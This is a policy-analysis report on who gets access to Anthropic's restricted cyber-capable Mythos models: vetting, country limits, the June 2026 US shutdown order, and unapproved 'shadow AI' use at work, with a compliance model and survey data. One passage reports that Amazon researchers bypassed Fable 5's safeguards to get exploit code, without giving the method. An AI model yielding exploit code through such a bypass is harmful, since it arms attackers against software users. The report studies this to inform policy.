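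Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has made the dispute irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks, which he reads as an admission that nobody can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. He is probably right that restriction can't last, but a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time, as Mozilla and Cloudflare did.

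Earlier controls on hacking tools show how a restriction can hurt defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between states on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to its list. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how such controls hindered researchers who shared software flaws across borders or earned money by finding them. After protests from 2015 to 2017, the US declined to apply the original wording, and the rule became narrower. Vetting avoids part of this problem because legitimate researchers can show who they are, but someone has to check them and applicants have to wait.

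The companies' best answer to the accusation of favouritism is to give customers the model's results without access to the model itself. A customer whose code Mythos scans gets a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to build an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. It lets security companies apply to build such tools on Mythos for their own customers, as long as those customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A clinic is most likely to benefit from Mythos through a security product it already pays for. But Anthropic's own scans are only for enterprise customers, so for now the clinic depends on what the security companies build and charge.

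Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to guide access instead. They argue that AI companies can't see classified intelligence about threats, and that the companies' programmes concentrate on expensive models and on finding flaws, while many defenders need cheap models and help fixing flaws. They estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They propose a task force to identify the most important systems, and agreements with AI companies that cover federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A federal programme for automated security testing could later extend to state and local governments.

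Companies have little commercial reason to seek out a county water utility, and government guidance would correct that weakness. The choice still would not be neutral, because officials would put federal systems first and leave out small businesses that run nothing critical. An independent body could publish criteria and hear complaints from both utilities and small businesses. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might be the right one to run this work in the medium term, but for now the company decides most applications itself.

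### Evidence on outcomes

There is good evidence that the models find real flaws. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the flaws that Claude models had reported in open-source software and confirmed 94% as real. In the May figures, only 62% of the 1,752 checked flaws that Mythos Preview had rated serious kept that rating. Of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of them may be false alarms.

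Epoch AI found, without relying on Anthropic's own count, that 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in the record month before Mythos Preview. AI almost certainly explains part of the rise. Greater interest in looking for bugs may explain some of the rest, and the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from Glasswing, OpenAI's programme or models on general sale.

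The early public record was thinner than the announcements suggested. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noted in June that Anthropic's dashboard had shown just 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. By November the dashboard listed 733 flaw identifiers. It also includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the company didn't alter the details.

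None of these figures counts attacks. Anthropic gives one example of a prevented loss, a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop, but this involved detecting fraud rather than fixing a flaw. Comparing break-ins at organisations inside and outside the programmes would be more informative, but the two groups differ so much in size and in how often criminals target them that a simple comparison would mislead. A more practical measure is how many small organisations had installed each fix by the time attackers could download a model as good as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's dashboard tracks fixes only until a project releases the patch.

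## Access limits by nationality and country

Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants for their strongest hacking models individually, but some people are excluded before vetting because of their country of residence or nationality. A person's country affects access to AI in three main ways, and money seldom helps.

| Limit | Who sets it | What excludes someone |
|---|---|---|
| List of supported countries | The AI company | Living in an unlisted country, or working for a firm with owners there |
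| Export control | A government | Nationality, or the country a product would go to |
| Invitation to a restricted programme | The AI company, often with the US government | The company didn't choose their organisation |

### Lists of supported countries

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI served 13 countries that Anthropic did not, according to OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* Nine are in Africa, including Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sudan, and the others are Afghanistan, Myanmar, Nicaragua and Yemen. Most of the 13 are among the world's poorest countries, and together they have about 500 million people. Neither company served China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

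Both companies are American, so US law probably doesn't force Anthropic to exclude the 13 countries. Anthropic attributes its regional limits in general to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Many of the 13 are at war or under US arms embargoes, and Anthropic may judge the legal risk to be higher than OpenAI does.

A fixed cost per country could also help explain these limits. If screening customers against sanctions lists and following local law costs a company $200,000 a year in each country, and each paying customer brings in $50 of profit a year, the company needs 4,000 paying customers to break even. That is easy in Spain and hard in South Sudan. This explanation fits Ethiopia less well, since it has more than 120 million people.

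Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred any firm more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the firm operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Companies from these regions, especially China, had been using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the intelligence services. It also fears that these companies could train rival models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

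These reasons are specific to China and similar states, but the rule covers every unsupported region. A Kenyan company with an Ethiopian majority owner would lose access on the same terms as a Chinese technology group's subsidiary in Singapore, although the arguments about military rivals and copied models hardly apply to the Kenyan company.

### Export controls on chips

Governments started by restricting hardware. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Every other country could import up to roughly 50,000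 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, or more if it struck a deal with Washington or a buyer won special approval.

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the national cap, so the rule would have had little effect on small buyers in capped countries, such as universities and hospitals. The caps mattered to countries that wanted to build large data centres.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The caps never took effect, so there are only forecasts of how much they would have harmed those countries.

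The rule would also have required licences to send the parameters of the strongest closed models to most countries, but it left foreigners free to use such models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that kind of use.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that it applied to non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check in real time which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone but left its older models running.

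The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. The inclusion of foreign staff was less novel, because American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export."

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), at least eight other models could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could still get from a Chinese company.

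Nationality was also a poor guide to who posed a danger. Anyone who knew the method could have used it, including an American criminal, but an export control applies only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality and had applied the order exactly, the method would still have worked for every citizen. The complete shutdown did more to contain the supposed danger than the order required.

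Officials had reason to act fast because the model was three days old and they could not yet know whether the method would also unlock more dangerous abilities. A short freeze during tests would have been a reasonable precaution. But Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company received only verbal evidence. Anthropic has a stake in this account, though the government later lifted the controls, which suggests that officials came to accept the safeguards once Anthropic had strengthened them.

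### Who bore the cost

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some American firms it considered "trusted", as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

| Group | What they lost |
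|---|---|
| Fable 5 users in every country | The model for about 18 days, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback |
| Approved American organisations with Mythos 5 | The model for two weeks |
| Foreign organisations with Mythos 5 | The model for longer, since on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating their return |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Use of their employer's newest models |
| Programmers, after the return | Some harmless coding requests, which a stricter filter now blocks |

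Ordinary users probably lost little, because few could have come to depend on a model in three days. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more damage.

Foreign organisations lost the most, and some had only just gained access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos at the start of June and lost it in the shutdown, while two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, describes the alarm in Canada's technology industry. Canada was also among the countries given access in June.

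Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome of the standoff a fragile truce. The next order could affect foreigners more, because Anthropic now collects identity documents from people who apply for its restricted models. Passports show nationality, though driving licences usually don't. If the company could cut off foreigners alone, American customers would keep their access and have less reason to press for a quick settlement.

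### Which countries received Mythos

Anthropic began the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, almost entirely with American organisations. Access then spread in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| April | Mainly American companies, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | Nobody for Mythos 5; some early testers kept the Preview |
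| 26 June | Some American organisations for Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers on Enterprise plans, who could have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Organisations and individuals that apply and pass Anthropic's checks |

Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists the countries in the June expansion as Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Thirteen of the 14 are rich countries, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. All but India and Switzerland were also in the top tier of the abandoned chip rule. Anthropic may have chosen the organisations with the most widely used software, which tend to be in rich allied countries, but the list looks much like one a government would draw up.

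More countries benefited than are on the list. Anthropic said most of the new partners supply critical infrastructure to many other countries, and promised to extend the programme much further geographically.

Countries with large companies and influential governments gained access by pressing for it. Ten days after the April launch, the Indian payment firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 were asking for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The Indian government also negotiated with American officials. Press reports then listed the organisations due for access as the technology groups Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and the national incident response team, CERT-In.

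In May, Japan's three largest banks were weeks from getting access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. On 2 June the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that the government and several financial institutions had access, as Jiji Press reported in *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. A poor country with no bank of that size and no regular contact with Anthropic has much less bargaining power.

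Open applications have since replaced much of this lobbying. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has no list of admitted nationalities, and a government's own testing team can apply for the middle tier. But Anthropic still requires a paid account, which excludes people in unsupported countries, and it reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. In biology, Anthropic offered its September Mythos model only to American organisations. It says that Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted organisations, but does not say how many of them are outside the United States. Approval figures by country would show whether open applications have changed the pattern.

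### Objections from banks and middle powers

Retail Banker International reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all institutions should have access to Mythos to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. His point about competition is strong for banks, because JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America were testing the model from the start, and a customer or regulator might reasonably trust a bank that had searched its systems with the best tool more than one that couldn't.

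His point about misuse is less convincing. Giving every institution access would create thousands more places where an employee could abuse the model or a thief could steal a login. His point makes more sense if the danger is an attacker who obtains a similar model while most banks still cannot find their own flaws. The June expansion included Germany but only partly met his demand, because Anthropic admitted only selected organisations.

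Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a broader objection on behalf of middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI company. It warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. It says middle powers can either align with the United States or China, offering public data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or coordinate with one another.

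Chatham House prefers coordination, partly because alignment "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". Nine days after it published that judgement on 3 June, the US government cut off Canada, Japan and the whole EU along with its rivals, which is good evidence for the claim. But coordination wouldn't have restored access either, since only the US government could lift the order.

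Small lenders in poor countries have a stronger grievance than large banks. Their customers may have no other savings, and a family that lives on a few dollars a day can't wait weeks for a bank to restore its account. An attack on a lender with 200,000 customers would affect far fewer people, though, than an attack on most of Anthropic's June partners, which could affect over 100 million.

Such a lender still gets the fixes if it rents its banking system from a supplier that uses Mythos. It loses most if a local programmer built its payment app, because nobody with access to Mythos is likely to look at the code.

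### When the security case justifies a country limit

Country limits are simple to apply, and they can stop people whom individual checks would miss. Whether their benefits outweigh their harms depends mostly on how well those checks work. In a hypothetical example, one applicant in 1,000 from country A wants to misuse a model, compared with one in 5,000 from country B.

| Policy | Malicious users admitted from A | Malicious users admitted from B |
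|---|---|---|
| Exclude A, admit B without checks | None | 1 in 5,000 |
| Check everyone and catch 90% of malicious applicants | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |

With good checks, users from country A pose less risk than unchecked users from country B. Excluding country A on top of those checks would shut out 9,999 honest people for each malicious one.

Identity checks might catch few malicious applicants who work for a government, because a state can give its hackers genuine passports, registered companies and convincing employment records. The case for excluding a country by name is therefore strongest for states that have skilled hacking services and can compel their companies to cooperate. Anthropic makes this argument about China. The case is weak for Ghana or Peru, whose criminals would face the same checks as American ones.

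Weak enforcement is a better reason for caution about small countries. An American company can sue a customer in Ohio who breaks its terms, or report them to the police, but it may get no help from the courts in a country with few cybercrime investigators. Verifying a business is also harder where company registers are incomplete. These problems call for closer checks and for tools that return only a list of flaws and patches, but they don't require a complete ban, because the company can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model if it detects abuse.

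### Effects so far and effects still predicted

Critics expect limits on access by country to weaken the defences of poorer countries, make them dependent on a few American firms and push them towards Chinese models. Part of each prediction has come true, but the most serious consequences are still only predicted.

| Concern | What has happened | What critics predict |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker defence | Glasswing's first partners found over 10,000 serious flaws before most countries had access | More successful attacks on excluded countries |
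| Dependence | One American order cut off customers worldwide the same day | Washington uses access as a bargaining tool |
| Move to Chinese models | Chinese developers have released strong models that anyone can download | Poorer countries adopt them because of the limits |

Being less able to find software flaws makes a country less secure only if attackers exploit flaws that its defenders would otherwise have found and fixed. Updates to shared software protect every country that installs them, so the danger is greatest in software written locally, such as tax systems. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) rightly considers institutional capacity as well as access. A government with no engineers to repair its systems would gain little from a longer list of flaws.

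Weak defences in one country can also hurt others. Chatham House cites the 2017 attack in which malicious software spread through more than 200,000 computer systems around the world and disrupted English hospitals. This risk gives rich countries a selfish reason to help poorer ones, and a reason not to keep honest defenders out. But it is unclear whether access to a restricted model would have helped in 2017, since many of the affected computers lacked an update that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

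Dependence on American suppliers is the best documented concern, because the June order showed that a customer can lose access to a model within hours for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. American customers face the same risk in principle, but they can vote, sue and lobby in Washington. Using several suppliers gives only partial protection, since the US government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike.

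A model that runs on the customer's own machines can't be withdrawn this way, and open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A ministry that lost Fable 5 in June had good reason to try one, but the shutdown was short and older Claude models still worked. Data on how many organisations switched and stayed with the new model would test the prediction, and Anthropic's records of cancelled accounts could supply part of it.

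Chinese models may become less freely available. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports.

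Poorer countries could therefore keep the models they have already downloaded but might wait longer for later ones. The draft would also make the less private way of using a model easier. A foreign ministry could type its documents into a Chinese company's website without a licence, but the company might need one to install the same model in the ministry's own data centre. The final rules may differ.

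### Giving excluded countries a voice

Chatham House wants middle powers to build on an existing network that shares information about AI risks and includes the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan. It proposes that the network share warnings of attacks and support cross-border response teams. Countries could also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, because the companies want their trust as customers and have an interest in avoiding large disruptions. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host private channels for use in a crisis.

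Such a bloc would have some influence over Anthropic's choice of partners, since pressure from India and Japan seems to have worked. It would have less influence over American export controls. Kenya's membership matters because a bloc of rich countries could easily win access for themselves and leave other countries with no more than they had before.

Anthropic argues that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards. The scale would measure how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. The June method would have scored low on added ability if, as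 Anthropic reports, at least eight other models could do the same.

This would make sudden shutdowns less likely, which would help users everywhere. But American companies are leading the drafting, and an American law would give Anthropic a hearing without necessarily giving one to a hospital in Nairobi that had lost its tools. Congress could require officials to consider how any order would affect foreign users, give reasons for it, and set an end date, while still allowing a short emergency freeze.

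A more practical first step would be to give access to one public body in each country. A national incident response team could scan tax systems, hospital software and small lenders' apps, spreading the cost across them. India's CERT-In has reportedly been admitted, which sets a precedent, though India has far more engineers than most excluded countries. Some governments would use the same tool against journalists or opponents, so a company might give their teams only lists of flaws and patches for code they can show they own. Anthropic already offers such scans to Enterprise customers, and extending them to national teams in poorer countries would need funding but no new technology.

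## Unapproved use of AI where no approved tool is available

Unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", means using an AI tool that is forbidden or hasn't been cleared under the applicable rules. An AI company can enforce a country limit by closing accounts. Courts, hospitals and employers have less control, because the tool they forbid is often a free website that anyone can open on a phone. Someone who can't meet the conditions for using AI can therefore ignore them.

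### When breaking the rule pays

A simple model assumes that a person obeys a rule if

pS + L > U − A.

U is the value to her of the forbidden tool and A is the value of the best permitted one, so U − A is what she gives up by obeying. The chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is S, so pS is her expected penalty. L is the weight she gives to obeying a rule she accepts as legitimate.

In a hypothetical case, two lawyers handle confidential documents under the same rule. For both, U = 100, pS = 20 and L = 30, so each obeys if she would give up less than 50 by doing so. One works at a large firm with an enterprise account worth 90 to her (A = 90), so she gives up 10 and obeys. The other is a sole practitioner with no permitted tool (A = 0). She would give up 100 by obeying, so she breaks the rule.

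If both lawyers stop accepting the rule, so that L = 0, the firm lawyer still obeys because the expected penalty of 20 exceeds the 10 she gives up. The sole practitioner was already breaking the rule while she accepted it. The lack of a permitted alternative can therefore cause non-compliance without any loss of legitimacy. Legitimacy changes the outcome only when a lawyer gives up between 20 and 50 by obeying, as does a third lawyer whose permitted tool is worth 60.

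| Value of the permitted tool (A) | Cost of obeying (U − A) | If she accepts the rule (L = 30) | If she doesn't (L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | Obeys | Obeys |
| 60 | 40 | Obeys | Breaks it |
| 0 | 100 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The rule-maker would have to raise the expected penalty from 20 to more than 70 to make the sole practitioner obey through punishment alone. Giving her a permitted tool worth more than 50 would also work, even if it were not as good as the large firm's.

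The approved tool also has to keep up with the forbidden one. If consumer chatbots improve until U = 150 while the firm's approved tool is still worth 90, the firm lawyer gives up 60 by following the rule and starts breaking it too. An approval process that takes a year can cause this even in a rich organisation.

The model leaves out some differences between the lawyers. The sole practitioner has no IT department watching her, so her p is probably lower. It also assumes that people know the rule, which many don't. And it counts harm to clients only if she cares about them, although they bear most of the risk.

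### How many workers use unapproved tools

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, a consulting firm, paid for part of it, and the university's researchers ran it independently. Among workers who use AI, 44% said they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work, and 31% said they did so sometimes or more often. About half had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

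Such behaviour was most common among workers whose employers had banned generative AI, at 67%. The rate was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among workers who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. The researchers concluded that outright bans may be ineffective, but the percentages don't establish that, because only people who use AI answered the question, which leaves out workers who obeyed a ban by giving up AI.

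A ban can raise the rate of misuse among AI users while reducing the number of people who misuse AI. For example, in a hypothetical company of 100 workers with no AI policy, 70 use AI and 23 of those (33%) misuse it. After the company bans AI, 40 of the 70 stop using it and 30 still use some form of it, of whom 20 (67%) misuse it. Employers may also be more likely to ban AI after they discover misuse, which would link bans to higher misuse rates even if the bans worked well.

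The German figure is much lower than the Melbourne one. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, reports that 45% of employees use AI with their employer's knowledge and one in ten use it without their employer knowing. The Melbourne figure is about 32% of all workers, since 73% use AI and 44% of those have broken a policy. The surveys measured different things, because an employee can break a policy openly, or use AI secretly where no policy exists.

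Many employers have no AI policy for staff to break. Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), a representative telephone survey of 604 German companies with at least 20 staff, found that only 23% had rules on AI tools. Employees' use of generative AI for work on their own initiative, for example through private accounts, was widespread in 8% of companies, and another 17% knew of isolated cases. These figures will have missed some use that managers didn't know about.

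Companies with a commercial interest in the subject paid for most of the other surveys. Those in the table come from Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, TechInformed, TechIntelPro, Microsoft, and Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026).

| Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, a security news site | Over 1,000 US employees | 59% use unapproved tools, including 93% of executives and senior managers |
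| Lenovo, a computer maker | 6,000 employees of organisations with 1,000 or more staff | Up to a third use AI outside the IT department's oversight |
| BlackFog, a security company | 2,000 UK and US employees of companies with over 500 staff | 63% think using AI without IT oversight is acceptable if no approved option exists |
| Microsoft, which sells a workplace AI assistant | UK employees | 41% use unapproved tools because they know them from private life, and 28% because their company has no approved one |
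| Studio Graphene, a design studio | 500 UK managers, directors and executives | 48% know of or suspect unapproved use |

A security company sells more if unapproved use looks common and dangerous, so the totals may be too high. The reasons employees gave Microsoft are more useful. Some use unapproved tools because they have no approved alternative, but more do so out of habit.

BlackFog's result suggests that L and A in the model may not be independent. If people feel less bound by a rule that leaves them with no permitted tool, the sole practitioner's L would be lower than the firm lawyer's. But the 63% figure measures what people find acceptable, not what they do when they have no approved tool, and the survey included nobody at a small company.

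### Small and large organisations

The model predicts more unapproved use in small organisations if they are less likely to supply a tool. This is the case in Germany, where Bitkom reports that 23% of companies with 20 to 99 staff give employees access to generative AI, compared with 36% of those with 100 to 499 and 43% of those with 500 or more.

Official figures mostly show that larger organisations are more likely to use AI. IAB's *Verbreitung von KI nach Betriebsgröße, Betriebsalter und Branchen* (2026), from Germany's institute for employment research, reports that 21% of workplaces with fewer than ten staff used generative AI, compared with 48% of those with 200 or more. In the United States, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and firms with at least 20 employees used it most, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees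 Biggest AI Users* (2026). The gap was small in Ireland, where Trinity College Dublin (2026) found active use in 42% of small and medium-sized organisations and 44% of large ones.

These surveys asked employers, whose staff may use AI without telling them, so IAB (2026) treats its figures as a lower bound. The low rate at small workplaces could mean that their staff rarely use AI, or that they use it on private accounts. A restriction may be protecting people in the first case, but probably not in the second.

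The model depends on the share of staff who use unapproved tools in small and in large organisations, but there seems to be no good measurement of this. Bitkom doesn't break down private use by company size. The Melbourne survey compares workers by income, age and industry, but not by the size of their employer. Lenovo and BlackFog left out small firms.

Studio Graphene's survey compares companies by size, and its result goes against the prediction. In companies with more than 250 employees, 54% of managers knew of or suspected unapproved use, against 48% overall. But a manager can answer yes because of a single employee, and large companies have more employees. If each employee had a 1% chance of using an unapproved tool, a 10-person firm would have a 10% chance of containing at least one who did, and a 250-person firm a 92% chance. The slightly higher figure for large companies is therefore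 compatible with much more unapproved use per employee in small ones.

### People who already have an approved tool

Unapproved use is also common among senior and well-paid people. In the Cybernews survey, nearly all the senior managers used unapproved tools, and approved tools often fell short of what employees needed. In the Melbourne survey, high earners were slightly more likely than others to break AI policies, even after the researchers allowed for how often they used AI. This is the opposite of what would be expected if poverty drove people to break the rules.

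The model can account for this. A senior manager's time is expensive, so a slightly better tool is worth more to her and her U is high. Her p is low because few people check on her. She may also think that rules on AI are meant for people who understand it less, which lowers her L. The model concerns the difference between the forbidden tool and the permitted one, which can be large even for a rich person if the approved tool is clumsy.

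High rates of unapproved use are weak evidence that a restriction is unfair to poorly resourced people, because some of those who break it have a good approved tool and prefer another. To separate them from people who lack a good approved tool, a survey would have to ask each respondent whether they had an approved tool for that particular task and how good it was.

### Before and after an approved tool arrives

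No published survey seems to have measured unapproved use in the same organisation before and after it supplied an approved tool, which would be the most direct test. The effect of supplying one is therefore unknown, though some figures limit how large it can be.

An MIT study found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal ones, according to Fortune (2025). At least 30% of companies must therefore have had both, which is at least three-quarters of those that had bought a subscription, so buying one evidently doesn't end personal use. However, the study rests on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, and one employee with a personal account is enough to put a company in the 90%.

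Some individual workers also use both public tools and tools from their employer. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of workers who use AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Some of them may have had permission to use the public tools.

Trends over time are also a poor test of whether supplying approved tools reduces unapproved use. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of German companies using AI rose from 20% to 36%, and the share with widespread private use doubled from 4% to 8%. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers now use unapproved tools every month even though their employers are supplying more AI. But AI became more useful and more familiar to everyone over this period, so unapproved use might have risen faster if employers had supplied nothing.

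A large employer could settle much of this cheaply by introducing an approved tool in some departments a few months before the others and comparing how often staff in each group opened consumer chatbots on its network. Visits from private phones wouldn't appear in the records, so it would also need an anonymous survey. The model predicts that consumer chatbot use would fall a lot where the new tool does most of what a consumer chatbot does, and hardly at all where it is slow or blocks common tasks.

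### Doctors, lawyers and public officials

The best academic evidence comes from healthcare. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors who used AI in their work, 64% of those invited. None of the questions mentioned unauthorised tools. One asked, "How has AI changed the way you perform your work tasks?" The researchers had not expected answers about unapproved use, and restarted their analysis when they found them.

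Most of the tools the doctors described were general chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, which they used through personal accounts and private devices. One doctor entered a patient's history and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Another used a chatbot to turn complex radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Some used AI out of curiosity, and several had programmed their own tools.

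Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors mainly use unapproved AI to make up for the lack of approved tools, which fits the model. But they didn't compare doctors who had an approved tool with doctors who had none. They also included only doctors who already used AI, so they can't estimate how common unapproved use is. The answers date from December 2023 and January 2024, and hospitals have adopted many AI tools since then.

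The Swedish case also differs from that of the two lawyers because the rule didn't favour rich hospitals over poor ones. Under EU law, software meant for diagnosis has to pass a formal assessment before doctors use it on patients. ChatGPT had not passed one, so neither a university hospital nor a village clinic could approve it for diagnosis. More than half of the respondents worked in public hospitals. A rule that leaves doctors without a permitted tool can therefore lead to unapproved use without widening the gap between well and poorly resourced institutions.

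Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the Swedish study, argue that health systems must evaluate tools faster and do so openly. This would raise A without weakening the protection. It would help a small clinic only if somebody else did the evaluating, because small clinics face the same obstacles to testing as small hospitals. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, surveyed all 70 clinicians in one department of a large American academic hospital, so their study can't show whether staff at small hospitals behave differently.

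Court cases document unapproved AI use in law, but apparently no survey compares sole practitioners with lawyers at large firms. Alan Tillman, the self-represented defendant whom a Kansas court barred from using AI on Airbnb's documents, had a business account and broke the order because he never certified the account's safeguards. Such cases are weak evidence of how common violations are, because courts learn only of people who get caught or admit it. A litigant who uses a free chatbot at home to read confidential documents, in violation of an order like the one in *Morgan*, is unlikely to be caught.

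Evidence on public bodies is just as thin. In the Melbourne survey, government workers were among the least likely to use AI, and inappropriate use did not differ by industry after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use. In Germany, 28% of workplaces in public administration use generative AI, compared with 24% of all workplaces. Neither source separates local from national government. American towns can now get discounts on ChatGPT and Claude, and some could provide evidence on local government if they recorded their staff's use of consumer chatbots before and after buying.

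### People who stop using AI

Some people with no approved tool don't use AI at all. In the Melbourne survey, 27% of workers never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools weren't helpful or necessary for their work, 14% that the tools weren't approved or allowed, and 12% that they had no access or didn't want to pay. So about 4% of all workers avoid AI at least partly because of a rule, while about 32% have broken one.

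The true share of cautious people is probably higher than 4%, since that figure leaves out everyone who uses AI less than they would like. The researchers also found that workers used AI slightly less often where their employer had stronger governance, such as monitoring and clear accountability. This could be because workers there are more cautious or because such employers prevent pointless uses.

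*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that disallowed generative AI. Some of the eight used it secretly and took care to leave no trace, while another participant said, "I will try my best to not use it". One person who sometimes had other employees reporting to them had "turned a blind eye" when the work was good and the use seemed responsible, which lowers the risk of being penalized for everyone on that team.

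AI can be more useful to these workers than to sighted colleagues. One described being unable to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while people in a meeting waited. In the model, a ban harms such a worker more than a sighted colleague, even though both have the same employer and neither has a permitted tool. An employer could reduce this difference by approving one tool only for disabled staff, as an accommodation.

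When only some people obey, the restriction also opens a gap among the poorly resourced. Suppose a second sole practitioner has L = 90, so she obeys even though she has no permitted tool and gets no benefit from AI. The first sole practitioner, who breaks the rule, gets 100 less an expected penalty of 20, and the lawyer at the large firm gets 90. Both keep most of the benefit of AI, so the second sole practitioner bears most of the burden of the rule and may lose clients to both.

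Non-compliance also reduces the rule's benefit. In the earlier example of a 10-user office that couldn't afford to comply, keeping the office off an insecure tool was worth $5,000 a year if the expected harm was $2,000 per user and everyone obeyed. If half the users keep using the tool, the benefit falls to $2,500. That figure might also understate the harm to clients, since people who hide their use of AI can't easily ask a colleague to check its answers.

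## Whether unequal rules lose their legitimacy

In the compliance model, L is the weight a person gives to obeying a rule she accepts as legitimate. Critics of unequal safety restrictions make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that unequal burdens lower L, because people who can't meet a rule's conditions stop believing that its maker had the right to set it. The second is that people with a lower L break the rule.

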